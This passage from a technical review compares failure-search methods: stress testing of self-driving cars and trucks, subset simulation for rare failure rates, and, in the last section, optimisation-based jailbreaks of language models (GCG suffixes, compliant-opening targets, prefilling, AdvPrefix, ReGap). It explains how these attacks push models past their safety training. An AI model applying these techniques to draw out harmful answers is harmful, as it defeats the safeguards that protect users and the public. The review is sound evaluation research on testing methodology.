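| One of M = 80 | 3,200 | 80 | 4.4 |
| Fifty of M = 0.1 | 0.25 | 5 | 4.8 |

One jolt of M = 4 is as likely as four of M = 2, but its total penalty is half as large if each jolt is penalized by M, and about a third as large if each is penalized by log(1 + M). A search that minimizes the total penalty will therefore favor the single jolt. With M, one jolt of 4 gets the same total penalty as four of 1, although the four small ones are about 400 times as likely. With log(1 + M), one jolt of 80 standard deviations gets the same total penalty as four of 2.

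The distortion also changes the shape of the path. Suppose the search has to move a pedestrian a certain distance sideways within 50 steps. Both costs are lowest for a single push in the first step, because its effect lasts longest. The most likely way to move the pedestrian that far is a push that starts strong and fades over the whole run. The single push lowers the log-likelihood about 17 times as much as the fading one. In the scenario with two pedestrians, the deep reinforcement learning search made one of them turn slightly at the start and then hold a steady course. That fits the calculation, although one path can't show that the cost was the reason.

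Small disturbances have the opposite problem, as the last row of the table shows. They barely affect the likelihood, but both costs add up quickly. In the original study, the tree search couldn't reduce the sensor noise to exactly zero. It scored −131 in the first scenario, against −62 for deep reinforcement learning, and would have scored −71 without the noise. Koren and colleagues conclude that deep reinforcement learning finds likelier failures, but part of the gap in scores may come from the cost formula.

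### Searching without the distance term

If the distance term encourages the search to steer pedestrians into cars, the tester could remove it. Koren and Kochenderfer removed it in the harder crosswalk scenarios described at the start, though they did so because they wanted a search that works when nobody knows a good measure of closeness. Their method adapts Go-Explore, an algorithm known for solving a video game in which rewards are rare.

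Go-Explore keeps a pool of situations it has reached, each identified by the step number and a rounded version of the latest disturbance. To start a new run, it picks a situation from the pool, replays the disturbances that led there and continues at random. It favours situations that have led to good scores and those it has rarely visited. Only Go-Explore still found failures in the longest runs, but tree search found more probable failures in the shorter ones.

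A second phase, the backward algorithm, starts from a known failure and searches for a more likely version of it. It trains a neural network to cause the collision from a point near the end of the failing run, then gradually moves the starting point back until the network can cause a failure from the beginning. At each stage, the network can depart from the original run if that earns a better score. This improved the failures from all three search methods, but the score still used plain M, so its measure of likelihood has the distortion described above.

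Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, used the backward algorithm to transfer failures from a simple simulator to a detailed one, where each step takes much longer. Their stated reward also has no distance term. If the starting point moves back five times in a row without producing a failure in the detailed simulator, the program rejects the original failure as spurious. Many of these checks are short because training begins near the end of the run.

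In four comparisons, the method needed between 5 and 44 percent as many detailed simulation steps as a direct search. The largest reduction, from 135,000 steps to 6,330, came when the detailed simulator added a realistic laser-sensor system. The total number of steps, including those in the simple simulator, did not always fall. When the simulators differed only in the length of their time steps, the method used 25,600 simple steps and 19,760 detailed ones, slightly more in total than the 44,800 detailed steps of the direct search.

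The team also tried the method on DriveSim, a commercial simulator from the chipmaker NVIDIA. After 265,450 steps in the simple simulator, the method found a failure in DriveSim in 4,060 steps, which took ten hours. The car still used the driving model that ignores people on the kerb, so this demonstrates the search method more than it tests a realistic car. The team warns that failures that exist only in DriveSim may be harder to find this way.

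Without the distance term, the search is no longer rewarded for closeness, but the collisions it finds may still not be the car's fault. In both studies, any collision could still count as the target event, whoever was at fault, and the search still controlled the pedestrian.

### A commercial truck

Most of these tests used simple driving models that fail easily. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested a self-driving truck company's planner, the software that decides how a vehicle moves. In the test, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the search adds errors to the position that the truck perceives. The step reward is the actual log-likelihood of the errors, so it avoids the Mahalanobis distortion. The end penalty still grows with distance, measured at the closest point of the run.

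Random sampling produced no collisions in 2,000 runs. After training, adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 94.6 percent of 300 runs, but they followed similar patterns. The team also tried Delecki and colleagues' generative method, which caused only nine collisions in 300 runs. These were more varied and much more likely under the model, with an average log-likelihood of −1,491, against −2,870 for adaptive stress testing. The likelihood comparison is rough because each run's log-likelihood is totalled only up to the collision, and the runs may differ in length.

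A correct likelihood term was therefore not enough to lead the search to likely failures. The size of the end penalty may be one reason. In preliminary runs, increasing its constant part from 1,000 to 10,000 raised the share of failures from 72 to 96 percent but lowered the average log-likelihood from −2,124 to −5,360. The search also added errors to the right before the collision, even though only errors to the left help cause one.

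Warner and colleagues attribute five of the generative method's nine collisions to the planner. They call the other four unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake at more than 7 metres per second squared. But the braking a truck needs rises steeply as the gap closes, and on average it passed this limit only 0.23 seconds before impact. A truck can also reach that point because its planner failed to brake seconds earlier, so a planner mistake may have led to some of the four collisions.

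## Estimating failure rates: when the score leads to the rarer failure

Unlike adaptive stress testing, random sampling measures how often a system fails, but it takes many runs when failures are rare. Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, calculates that estimating a failure probability of one in 10,000 with a typical error of 10 percent takes a million runs. Šehić and Karamehmedović (2020) note in *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* that this is about 700 days of computing if each run takes a minute.

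Subset simulation needs far fewer runs. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced it in 2001 for buildings and bridges at risk from earthquakes. It splits a rare event into a series of more common ones and multiplies their probabilities. For example, each coin flip has a 1 in 2 chance of extending a run of heads, so the chance of ten heads in a row is ten halves multiplied together, or 1 in 1,024.

### How subset simulation works

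The method needs a limit-state function, which is a score that is positive when the system is safe and zero or below when it fails. A typical run goes as follows:

1. The program draws 1,000 tests at random from the conditions expected in use and computes their scores.
2. It sets a threshold that keeps the 100 tests with the lowest scores. The estimated probability of scoring that low is therefore 0.1.
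3. It grows 900 new tests from the 100 survivors, nine from each. To make a new test, it changes the inputs of the last one slightly, with a preference for likely values. If the result scores above the threshold, it repeats the last test instead.
4. It sets a lower threshold that keeps the best 100 of these 1,000 tests, and continues in this way until the threshold reaches zero.
5. It multiplies the probabilities from all the levels. Each threshold contributes 0.1, and the last level contributes the share of its tests that failed.

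If the program sets four thresholds above zero and 320 of the last 1,000 tests fail, the estimate is 0.1⁴ × 0.32, or 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. This estimate takes 4,600 runs. Random sampling would need about three million runs for a 10 percent error, although a single subset simulation usually has a larger error than that. Tests generated from the same survivor resemble each other, so Šehić and Karamehmedović recommend repeating the whole procedure to see how much the estimate varies.

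### Two failures and one misleading score

In an invented example, a test has two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂. Each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Failure A happens when x₁ is at least 4, which has a probability of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Failure B happens when x₂ is at least 5, which has a probability of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. A therefore accounts for 99 percent of all failures.

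The score is the smaller of 10(4 − x₁) and 5 − x₂. It is zero or below exactly when the system fails, so it classifies every test correctly. But in a typical test, both inputs are near 0, so the first term is about 40 and the second is about 5. The score therefore depends only on x₂ until x₁ is close to 4. The table shows which tests each threshold would keep with unlimited samples.

| Threshold | Tests kept | Share of all tests | Part of these with high x₁ |
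|---|---|---|---|
| 3.72 | x₁ ≥ 3.63 or x₂ ≥ 1.28 | 1 in 10 | 0.14% |
| 2.67 | x₁ ≥ 3.73 or x₂ ≥ 2.33 | 1 in 100 | 0.9% |
| 1.89 | x₁ ≥ 3.81 or x₂ ≥ 3.11 | 1 in 1,000 | 7% |
| 1.11 | x₁ ≥ 3.89 or x₂ ≥ 3.89 | 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 0 | x₁ ≥ 4 or x₂ ≥ 5 | 1 in 31,000 | 99% |

With unlimited samples, the method would give the right answer, because tests near A make up a growing share at each level. A real run starts with only 1,000 tests, and in 87 percent of runs none of them has an x₁ of 3.63 or more. Later tests can still reach A, but only if x₁ happens to rise that far while x₂ stays high. Most runs therefore end up at B, pass six thresholds instead of four, and give an estimate of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, which is about 110 times too low.

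A run that does start with one test near A will probably overestimate the failure rate by a factor of about seven, because such tests make up one in 1,000 of its sample but only one in 7,000 of the population. The average estimate over very many runs would be close to the true rate, although hardly any single estimate is.

Suppose the tester replaces 10(4 − x₁) with 4 − x₁. The same tests still fail, but about 91 percent of the tests that pass the first threshold now have a high x₁. The search moves towards A, and the estimate is close to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Even if the search loses B, it misses less than 1 percent of the total. The factor of 10 had masked A, as in the example of engine revs and road speed, except that here the search still found a real failure and the error was in the estimated rate.

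### Breitung's counterexamples

Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, gives several functions that lead subset simulation in the wrong direction. One has the same two failures as the invented example, but the slopes change along the way. The score is the smaller of two terms:

- The first is 0.85 − 0.1x₁ as long as x₁ is at most 3.5, and 4 − x₁ after that.
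- The second is 2.3 − x₂ as long as x₂ is at most 2, and 0.5 − 0.1x₂ after that.

A test scores 0.3 when x₂ reaches 2, which happens in 2.3 percent of tests, or when x₁ reaches 3.7, which happens in about one in 9,300. By the time the threshold falls below 0.3, nearly all the surviving tests have a high x₂. Beyond these values, the second term falls slowly as x₂ rises, and B is still far away, while the first term falls steeply as x₁ rises and reaches A just past 3.7.

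Another example is meant to show that two scores with the same failures can give different estimates. The system fails when x₁ is above 5 or x₂ is below −4. Using the smaller of 5 − x₁ and 4 + x₂ as the score, Breitung obtained the correct probability of about 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. Breitung then replaced 4 + x₂ with the S-shaped function 1/(1 + exp(−2(x₂ + 4))) − 0.5 and reported 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, which is the probability of the rarer failure (x₁ above 5) alone. The formula as printed doesn't seem to produce this result. The S-shaped term never exceeds 0.5, so it is the smaller term unless x₁ is above 4.5, and the search should move towards the more likely failure. Multiplying that term by 100 would give the reported behaviour without changing which inputs fail, so it is still true that two scores with the same failures can give different estimates.

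In a third example, the score peaks at the two safest places, to the left and right of the starting area. The nearest failures are on the left, near x₁ = −4.3. To reach them, a search has to cross the left peak, where the score rises from 8 to almost 26. Moving x₂ up or down lowers the score immediately, but the failures in those directions are more than 5 from the centre and much rarer.

The distribution of the inputs can also lead a search to the rarer failure. Breitung uses the smooth score 0.1(52 − 1.5x₁² − x₂²), but gives x₂ a heavy upper tail above 3.5, so that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. The samples moved towards large positive or negative x₁, even though x₁ alone causes a failure only about four times in a billion and x₂ alone causes one about twice in a million.

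Šehić and Karamehmedović state that as the thresholds fall, the shape of the region they enclose must gradually approach the shape of the true failure region. Otherwise, the program may sample in the wrong direction. These examples all break that assumption. In the invented example, tests with a high x₁ make up 0.14 percent of the first region and 99 percent of the last, so the early survivors are a poor guide to the failures.

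A search can miss some failure regions and still estimate the failure rate roughly correctly. Breitung also tried the score 15 − |x₁x₂|, which has four identical failure regions, one in each corner. Of 50 runs, nine found all four regions, 29 found three, 11 found two and one found a single region. Breitung warns that missing regions may lead to underestimates. But the regions are mirror images, so each threshold keeps the same share of tests in every corner. Multiplying these shares can therefore give roughly the right failure rate even when a run loses some corners, though the tester would have an incomplete picture of how the system fails.

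### Keeping several searches alive

One remedy is to keep the search from concentrating on the most promising region. In *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026) borrow an idea from evolutionary algorithms, which use "niches" to preserve different solutions. Their program runs small searches one at a time. Each search generates ten tests, continues from the best one, and stops when it reaches a failure or makes no progress.

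Later searches must avoid niches that earlier ones have reached. To decide whether two tests share a niche, the program runs a third test halfway between them. If the midpoint is further from failure than both, the program places the two tests in separate niches. In the invented example, the failures at (4, 0) and (0, 5) both score 0, while their midpoint, (2, 2.5), scores 2.5, so the program places them in separate niches.

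Once the program has found B, though, almost any ordinary starting point in this example would fall in B's niche. The program therefore adds more and more random noise to the starting points it tries until one falls outside the known niches, so finding A would depend on this noise.

The program then estimates the failure rate by importance sampling. It fits a distribution to the failures it has found and draws new tests from that distribution. Failures are more common among these tests than in use, so the program weights each failing test by its probability density in use divided by its density under the fitted distribution.

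Kinnear and DiazDelaO compared their method with two established ones, running each 100 times per problem. Sequential importance sampling closely resembles subset simulation but replaces the hard thresholds with weights that gradually become stricter. Improved cross-entropy refines the cross-entropy method from the flight-plan tests. They tried several settings for improved cross-entropy and reported the best, but kept the same settings for their own method throughout.

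The table shows average estimates, in failures per million, for versions with about 100 inputs. The brackets give the standard deviation between runs as a percentage of the average. The first two problems are Breitung's piecewise and two-peaked functions. To add inputs without changing the failure probability, the team replaced each original input with a scaled sum of many new ones.

| Problem | Reference value | Sequential importance sampling | Improved cross-entropy | Niching |
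|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise function | 31.8 | 29.5 (231%) | 0.27 (24%) | 30.6 (10%) |
| Two-peaked function | 11.2 | 8.5 (406%) | 1.7 (995%) | 10.9 (11%) |
| Two masses on springs | 24.8 | 21.0 (310%) | 7.9 (6%) | 22.0 (12%) |
| Vehicle suspension | 1.32 | 0 | 0.013 (382%) | 1.28 (10%) |

On the piecewise function, sequential importance sampling's estimates were accurate on average, but they fell into two groups, depending on whether a run reached the more common failure. Improved cross-entropy's estimates were consistent but more than 100 times too low, close to the probability of the rarer failure alone. On the two-peaked function, its spread of 995 percent is about the largest possible with 100 runs, so a single run must have accounted for almost all of the average.

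The system of masses and springs has two separate failure regions, one about three times as likely as the other. Improved cross-entropy estimated the failure rate at about a third of the reference value. Its estimates had a spread of only 6 percent, so a tester who repeated the method would have good reason to trust the result even though it was wrong.

Niching wastes simulations when there is only one failure region. On a financial problem with one such region and 252 inputs, it needed 35,600 simulations on average, compared with 23,300 for improved cross-entropy and 10,400 for sequential importance sampling. The program also collected only about ten failures to start from. If the number of important niches exceeds the chosen limit, the method will almost certainly underestimate the failure rate. Kinnear and DiazDelaO suggest raising the limit and rerunning the program if its estimate of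 the number of niches is close to the limit.

Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, combine subset simulation with adaptive importance sampling, which keeps adjusting the distribution that the tests come from. They note that an earlier method of this kind centred a single distribution on its best test, so it could converge on one failure region and miss the others. Their method adjusts many distributions at once and uses the tests from all rounds in the final estimate. They report that it captured multiple failure regions better than competing methods on their benchmarks. But it still lowers a threshold on the score from round to round, so in the invented example it would probably need at least one distribution to start near A.

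### Dividing up the input space

Part-X, one of the optimisers in the 2025 falsification competition, tries instead to account for the whole input space. It divides the space into boxes and fits a separate statistical model of the score in each (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021, *Part-X*). Each model predicts the scores of untested inputs and how uncertain each prediction is. The program labels a box safe if even the pessimistic predictions in it are above zero, and failing if even the optimistic ones are below zero. It splits undecided boxes into smaller ones and tests them further. It also runs some new tests in labelled boxes and can withdraw a label that no longer fits.

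Part-X runs some tests in every box, so a low score in one place can't draw the whole search there. But it estimates the share of the input space that fails, not the probability of failure in use. If both inputs in the invented example range from −6 to 6, the two failures cover about 24 percent of the square. A covers twice the area of B, although it is 110 times as likely. The tester could stretch the axes so that equal areas have equal probabilities, but A would then be a strip 0.003 percent as wide as the square, and Part-X could easily miss it.

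For their guarantee, Pedrielli and colleagues also assume that the score is smooth within each of a set of regions, that the first tests in a box produce an adequate model, and that the settings controlling the model's smoothness are known. A tester can't fully check these assumptions for a black-box system.

Part-X also gave doubtful ranges for requirements other than AT51 in the 2025 competition. With jumping pedals, it found violations of AT52, the second-gear version, in all ten trials, yet Khandait and colleagues list both ends of the range as zero. Random search needed 74.1 simulations on average to find a violation, which suggests that more than 1 percent of the tests fail. The range was also zero for CCx, a requirement on the gaps between five cars, although Part-X found violations in 19 of 20 trials across the two input formats.

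### What a tester can check

When the true failure regions are unknown, the tester can check the estimate by changing the score in a way that leaves the failures the same. In the invented example, multiplying or dividing one term by ten moves the estimate by a factor of about 110, a clear warning that it depends on the score. If the score combines several known requirements, the tester can also run subset simulation on each one separately. In the example, 4 − x₁ and 5 − x₂ would each lead to their own failure. Apart from sampling error, the sum of the two estimates is an upper limit on the total failure rate, because it counts twice any test that fails both ways.

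Repeating the method also helps if the tester looks at the individual estimates and not only their average. Estimates that fall into two distinct groups suggest that some runs missed a region. Close agreement is weaker evidence that no region was missed, as the results for improved cross-entropy show. Breitung adds that the estimates can be strongly skewed, so the usual confidence interval, based on their mean and standard deviation, may be meaningless. In 500 runs on a standard example, the logarithms of the estimates were much closer to a bell curve.

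The thresholds give little warning that a search has settled on the wrong failure. Breitung mentions an earlier proposal to look for sudden bends in the curve that shows how the probability falls with the score. This may help when a search is heading the right way but can't reach the failure region. But in the invented example, a run that settles on B produces a smooth curve, because it correctly measures the wrong failure. Breitung instead recommends searching from several starting points for the failure points closest to the centre of the input distribution. This gives the tester a list of separate regions to examine, though the list may be incomplete.

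Zuev notes that engineers often use random sampling to check other methods. This takes far fewer runs than estimating the rate precisely. If the true failure rate were 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, 100,000 random runs would have only a 3 percent chance of containing a failure. At 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, the chance would be 96 percent, so a single failure would cast serious doubt on the lower figure. If no run fails, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 3 in 100,000. This limit doesn't depend on the number of failure regions or the slope of the score, because random sampling uses only the verdicts.

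## Jailbreak search by the likelihood of a compliant opening

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a prompt, so a tester with access to its internals can calculate how likely it is to answer with a given piece of text, even a very unlikely one. Testers of cars and aircraft have no equivalent score. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used these probabilities to automate the search for jailbreaks. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, to a harmful request and repeatedly changes the suffix to make the model more likely to open its answer with the agreeing phrase "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request.

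### The loss and why it gives a direction

Let x be the whole prompt, including the suffix, and let t₁ to tₙ be the tokens of the agreeing opening. The score, called the loss, is

L(x) = −log p(t₁ | x) − log p(t₂ | x, t₁) − … − log p(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model starts its answer with exactly the chosen compliant opening. It is zero if the model is certain to do so and grows as the opening becomes less likely. At each step, GCG uses the model's gradients to estimate how each token change would affect the loss, and shortlists the most promising changes. It then computes the exact loss for a sample of these and keeps the change with the lowest loss.

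Suppose a change to the suffix raises the probability of the compliant opening from one in a trillion to one in a billion. The model will still refuse practically every time, so a judge that checks whether the answer is harmful will return the same verdict before and after. But the loss, which is the negative natural log of that probability, falls from 27.6 to 20.7. The loss also takes less computation than a verdict, because the model only has to process the prompt and the opening once instead of writing a whole answer, and it provides a gradient, which a yes-or-no verdict does not.

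Zou and colleagues used an opening that agrees to the harmful request and restates it as their target. They expected that a model whose most likely response is to agree would usually go on to give the harmful answer. They included the restatement because a suffix could raise the probability of a single word such as "Sure" by replacing the harmful request with a harmless one, such as a request for a joke. They also considered using a complete harmful answer, but the model may be more likely to word its answer differently, and they wanted suffixes that work on many requests rather than one.

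This seemed to work at first. The team trained one suffix for each of two open models, using 25 requests. With its suffix, Vicuna-7B made a reasonable attempt to answer all 25, and Llama-2-7B-Chat did so for 88 percent. On new requests, the rates were 98 and 84 percent.

### What the substitution drops

Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, compare this loss with the one a tester would ideally use, the negative logarithm of the total probability of all harmful answers:

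−log Σ p(y | x), summed over every harmful answer y.

A tester can't compute this sum because there are far too many such answers. But its relation to GCG's loss is simple. If A is the probability of the agreeing opening, the total probability of a harmful answer is

A × (harmful share of answers with this opening) + (1 − A) × (harmful share of all other answers).

GCG tries to increase A and ignores both shares. Two invented prompts show the effect.

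| | Prompt P | Prompt Q |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the agreeing opening | 0.9 | 0.001 |
| Harmful share of answers with this opening | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Harmful share of all other answers | 0 | 0.6 |
| Total probability of a harmful answer | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| GCG's loss | 0.1 | 6.9 |

GCG ranks P above Q, although Q draws harmful answers nearly seven times as often. If the tester counts every compliant opening as a successful jailbreak, most of the jailbreaks reported for P will be false positives. A careful judge would remove those, but the search would still rank P higher and could miss Q.

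### 800 answers labelled by hand

To find out how often the opening leads to harm, Zhu and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 with 50 harmful requests and labelled 800 answers by hand. An answer counted as a success for the attack only if it was complete and faithful, meaning on topic, detailed and realistic. They sorted the failures into three kinds:

- A direct refusal declines the request from the start.
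- An incomplete answer gives the agreeing opening, then stops or adds a disclaimer.
- An unfaithful answer goes on at length about something else. In one example, the model responded to a request about planting a bomb with gardening advice.

About 90 percent of the attacks failed on each model. The team built an automatic judge, which agreed with the hand labels 92 percent of the time on average. The table shows the judge's breakdown for GCG with a 20-token suffix, as percentages of all answers.

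| Model | Harmful | Direct refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 13.0 | 72.3 | 0.0 | 14.6 |
| Llama-3 | 12.8 | 45.6 | 22.1 | 19.5 |
| Llama-3.1 | 16.8 | 48.3 | 16.8 | 18.1 |
| Gemma-2 | 11.2 | 4.0 | 17.0 | 67.8 |

Jailbreaks succeed at similar rates on Llama-2 and Gemma-2, but when they fail, Llama-2 usually refuses while Gemma-2 rarely does. A test that only checks for refusals would therefore count nearly all of Gemma-2's answers as harmful. Even purpose-built judges reported success rates of up to nearly 40 percent on Gemma-2, compared with 10 percent when counted by hand.

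The team also used the hand labels to check whether a lower loss leads to more harmful answers. As the loss fell and the compliant opening became more likely, direct refusals became rarer, as intended. But incomplete and unfaithful answers replaced them, and more than 80 percent of attacks still failed at the lowest losses.

### Forcing the opening

The optimiser could still be the cause, perhaps because it didn't lower the loss far enough or because its suffixes disrupted the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues tested this by leaving the optimiser out. They wrote the agreeing opening into the start of the model's answer, a technique called prefilling, and let the model continue. This makes the loss zero, the lowest any search could reach. If the answers are still harmless, optimising the same score better won't help.

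Prefilling eliminated direct refusals, but it didn't produce significantly more harmful answers than GCG, because incomplete and unfaithful answers remained frequent. This is strong evidence against the objective, at least for these four models and this strict standard of success.

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports that most of 1,200 GCG suffixes made for a small Gemma-2 model had a higher success rate than random suffixes, even when the compliant opening was already in place. A suffix can therefore also affect what comes after the opening, which prefilling without a suffix doesn't measure. GCG's loss doesn't reward this effect, so GCG produces it only by chance.

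*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Output Prefix Jailbreaks* (2025) found that forcing an opening that contains the user's target led to much higher success rates than suffix attacks. This suggests that the opening is a better proxy on some models than on others, though it doesn't directly contradict Zhu and colleagues, since models and standards of success can differ between studies. Where the opening is a good proxy, the main difficulty for a suffix search may be producing it at all.

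### Better-chosen openings on Llama-3

Zhu and colleagues kept the form of the objective but chose the target openings separately for each model and request. They looked for openings that often led to complete and faithful answers when forced, and that the model was already fairly likely to produce before the search began. The first condition restores some of the information that GCG's loss leaves out. One version of the objective adds up the probabilities of several openings, so the search can make progress by raising any of them.

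The paper gives several figures for the improvement on Llama-3, which come from different set-ups. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| What the search could change | Usual opening | One chosen opening | Several chosen openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 20-token suffix | 12.8 | 54.6 | 54.0 |
| A 40-token suffix | 16.4 | 69.7 | 70.0 |
| The whole prompt, 40 tokens | 14.1 | 79.5 | not reported |

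The best-known figure, an increase from 14 to 80 percent, also appears in the abstract of the version published in 2025. It applies only when the search generates the whole prompt, which need not include the original request. Testers usually run GCG to add a suffix to an unchanged request, and in that setting the largest increase was from 16 to 70 percent.

The same automatic judge helped choose the openings and scored the results, which could have favoured the new objective. But scores from three other judges also showed large increases when the search generated the whole prompt. With StrongReject, the most accurate of the three against the hand labels, the rate rose from 14.5 to 84.2 percent.

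Targeting the usual opening also wasted extra search effort. When the search could change the whole prompt instead of only a 40-token suffix, direct refusals by Llama-3 fell from 37 to 16 percent, but incomplete and unfaithful answers rose from 46 to 70 percent, so the success rate fell slightly. With a chosen opening as the target, letting the search change the whole prompt raised the success rate by ten percentage points.

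The search succeeded on only 14 percent of requests to Llama-3 when it used the usual opening, although the model was open to attack on about four in five. A tester relying on that opening would therefore have missed most of the failures the same search could find, and might have judged the model fairly resistant. Zhu and colleagues suspect that developers trained newer models to avoid the familiar agreeing phrase, or to correct themselves after using it, and that this training doesn't carry over to other openings.

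The target's wording was part of the difficulty, because Llama-3 tends to begin with "Here" and rarely with "Sure". Dropping "Sure" from the target lowered the final loss, but the success rate stayed the same or rose only slightly. An opening that is easier to produce doesn't help much if the model then gives a harmless answer.

Even successful attacks may not produce the harm a tester is worried about. Zhu and colleagues note that none of the answers contained materially harmful information that wasn't already on the internet. They also used a second judge to compare the answers with those of a model without safety training. The answers obtained with GCG were more harmful only about 10 percent of the time with the usual opening, and 30 to 50 percent of the time with the chosen ones.

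### The reward gap

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, examined the loss on the target text for another model, Vicuna-13B. Attempts with a high loss generally failed, but so did a significant portion of those with a loss below 0.3. At a loss of 0.3, the probability of the target text is already 74 percent.

They propose a different score, ReGap, which compares the model with a reference model, ideally the same model before its safety training. For a prompt x, a harmless answer y⁺ and a harmful target y⁻, the score is

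ReGap = log [p(y⁺ | x) / p_ref(y⁺ | x)] − log [p(y⁻ | x) / p_ref(y⁻ | x)].

Each logarithm measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of that answer. If training made a refusal 100 times more likely and the harmful target 100 times less likely, ReGap is log 10,000, or 9.2. If a suffix cancels this preference, the score drops to zero. A negative score means that the probability of the harmful target, relative to that of the refusal, is higher in the trained model than in the reference model.

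ReGap separated successful attempts from failed ones much better than the loss did. Given one random attempt of each kind, ReGap ranked them correctly 97 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for the loss. Nearly every prompt with a ReGap score below zero succeeded.

These figures need caution because the team counted an attempt as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of refusals. The harmless answer in the formula is the model's own response to the plain request, which is usually a refusal. ReGap therefore includes almost the same thing that the success test checks, while GCG's loss doesn't. The harmful targets come from AdvBench, the benchmark that Zou and colleagues built for GCG, and they are also openings that agree to the request. So ReGap can predict whether the model will refuse, but an unfaithful answer could still get a very good score.

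Zero is not a reliable threshold either. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, ReGap stayed positive for every test request even with the suffixes added, but the method still succeeded on 4.8 percent of requests with one attempt each.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies still use GCG, and their results depend heavily on how they count successes. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared searching for refusal phrases with using GPT-4o as a judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison with a judge based on Qwen3-30B. The table gives GCG's success rates in percent.

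| Model | Study | No refusal phrase | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Tan and colleagues | 93.3 | 62.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Tan and colleagues | 68.7 | 39.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Tan and colleagues | not usable | 4.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | Nguyen and colleagues | 34 | 18 |
| Vicuna-7B | Nguyen and colleagues | 90 | 34 |
| Qwen3-8B | Nguyen and colleagues | 74 | 28 |

The gap between the last two columns is what one would expect if many answers that agree to the request contain no real harm. On Vicuna-7B, the judge counted 24 percent of answers as harmful when Nguyen and colleagues sent the requests without any attack. GCG therefore added only ten percentage points, or five of the 50 requests.

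Tan and colleagues also tried a version of GCG that sometimes accepts a worse suffix to escape local optima. On Llama-3.2-1B, the share of answers without a refusal phrase rose from 68.7 to 73.6 percent, but the share that GPT-4o judged harmful stayed about the same. The hand-labelled study also found that a better search for the opening did not lead to more harmful answers.

They attribute the low rate on GPT-OSS-20B to its size, but the three models also differ in their developers and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The searches were kept short to save computing and might have found more jailbreaks if they had run longer. On a separate set of harmful coding requests, the rate for GPT-OSS-20B was 12.3 percent.

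*Sockpuppetting* (2026) found that GCG did about as well as the plain request on Gemma and Llama-3.1. The paper suggests that newer models have probably been trained against well-known attacks, but notes that its version of GCG stops early when progress stalls, which may have hurt the results. The published success rates it collects for GCG on Llama-2-7B, all measured on AdvBench requests, range from 23.7 to 88 percent. Because these rates vary so much, a low rate from a single study is weak evidence that a model is safe.

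Researchers are still modifying the objective. *TAO-Attack* (2026) starts with a loss that encourages the harmful opening. Once the model's output is close enough to that opening, the method switches to a loss that penalises answers that only look harmful, and it switches back if refusals return. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues also note, in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, that the opening is often easy to produce but the model frequently doesn't follow it with a harmful answer. Other methods have a judge score the answers during the search.

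*TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), an open-source toolkit for this kind of search, includes 16 losses. Ben-Tov and Sharif observe that alternative losses have worked against defences but have not become standard in common benchmarks, "risking a false sense of security". The missed failures on Llama-3 are an example of that risk.

### Suffixes that nobody would type

A GCG suffix usually looks like a jumble of words and punctuation. Xie and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts a text less well. A perplexity of 20 means that each token was, on average, about as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. GCG's suffixes for Vicuna-13B had a perplexity of about 105,000, compared with less than 20 for suffixes from two methods designed to produce readable text.

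Ordinary users don't send such text, and attackers may seldom do so either. Zou and colleagues describe manual attempts to trick a model as the main way people attacked these systems in 2023. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* cites evidence that stories and ready-made templates are effective, although which attacks work best depends on the model and the benchmark. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaking, reports that methods like GCG generally need access to the model's internals and a search that takes a lot of compute, and that their suffixes may work less well on closed or strongly aligned models. GCG's success rate is therefore weak evidence of how often a model gives harmful answers in use.

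The usual defense of searches that find unnatural prompts is that a search for the worst case doesn't have to find typical inputs. If a developer says that no prompt can make a model give a certain answer, one garbled prompt that does so disproves the claim. An attacker can also choose an unlikely input because it works, and doesn't always need access to the target model to find one. Zou and colleagues made suffixes using open models and tried them on commercial ones. For 86.6 percent of requests to GPT-3.5, at least one suffix worked, compared with 46.9 percent for GPT-4 and only 2.1 percent for Claude 2. They suspect that the suffixes worked well on the GPT models partly because Vicuna, one of the open models, was trained on ChatGPT's answers. Searching for longer sometimes made the suffixes less effective on other models, so a lower loss on the open models could mean a worse attack on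 the target.

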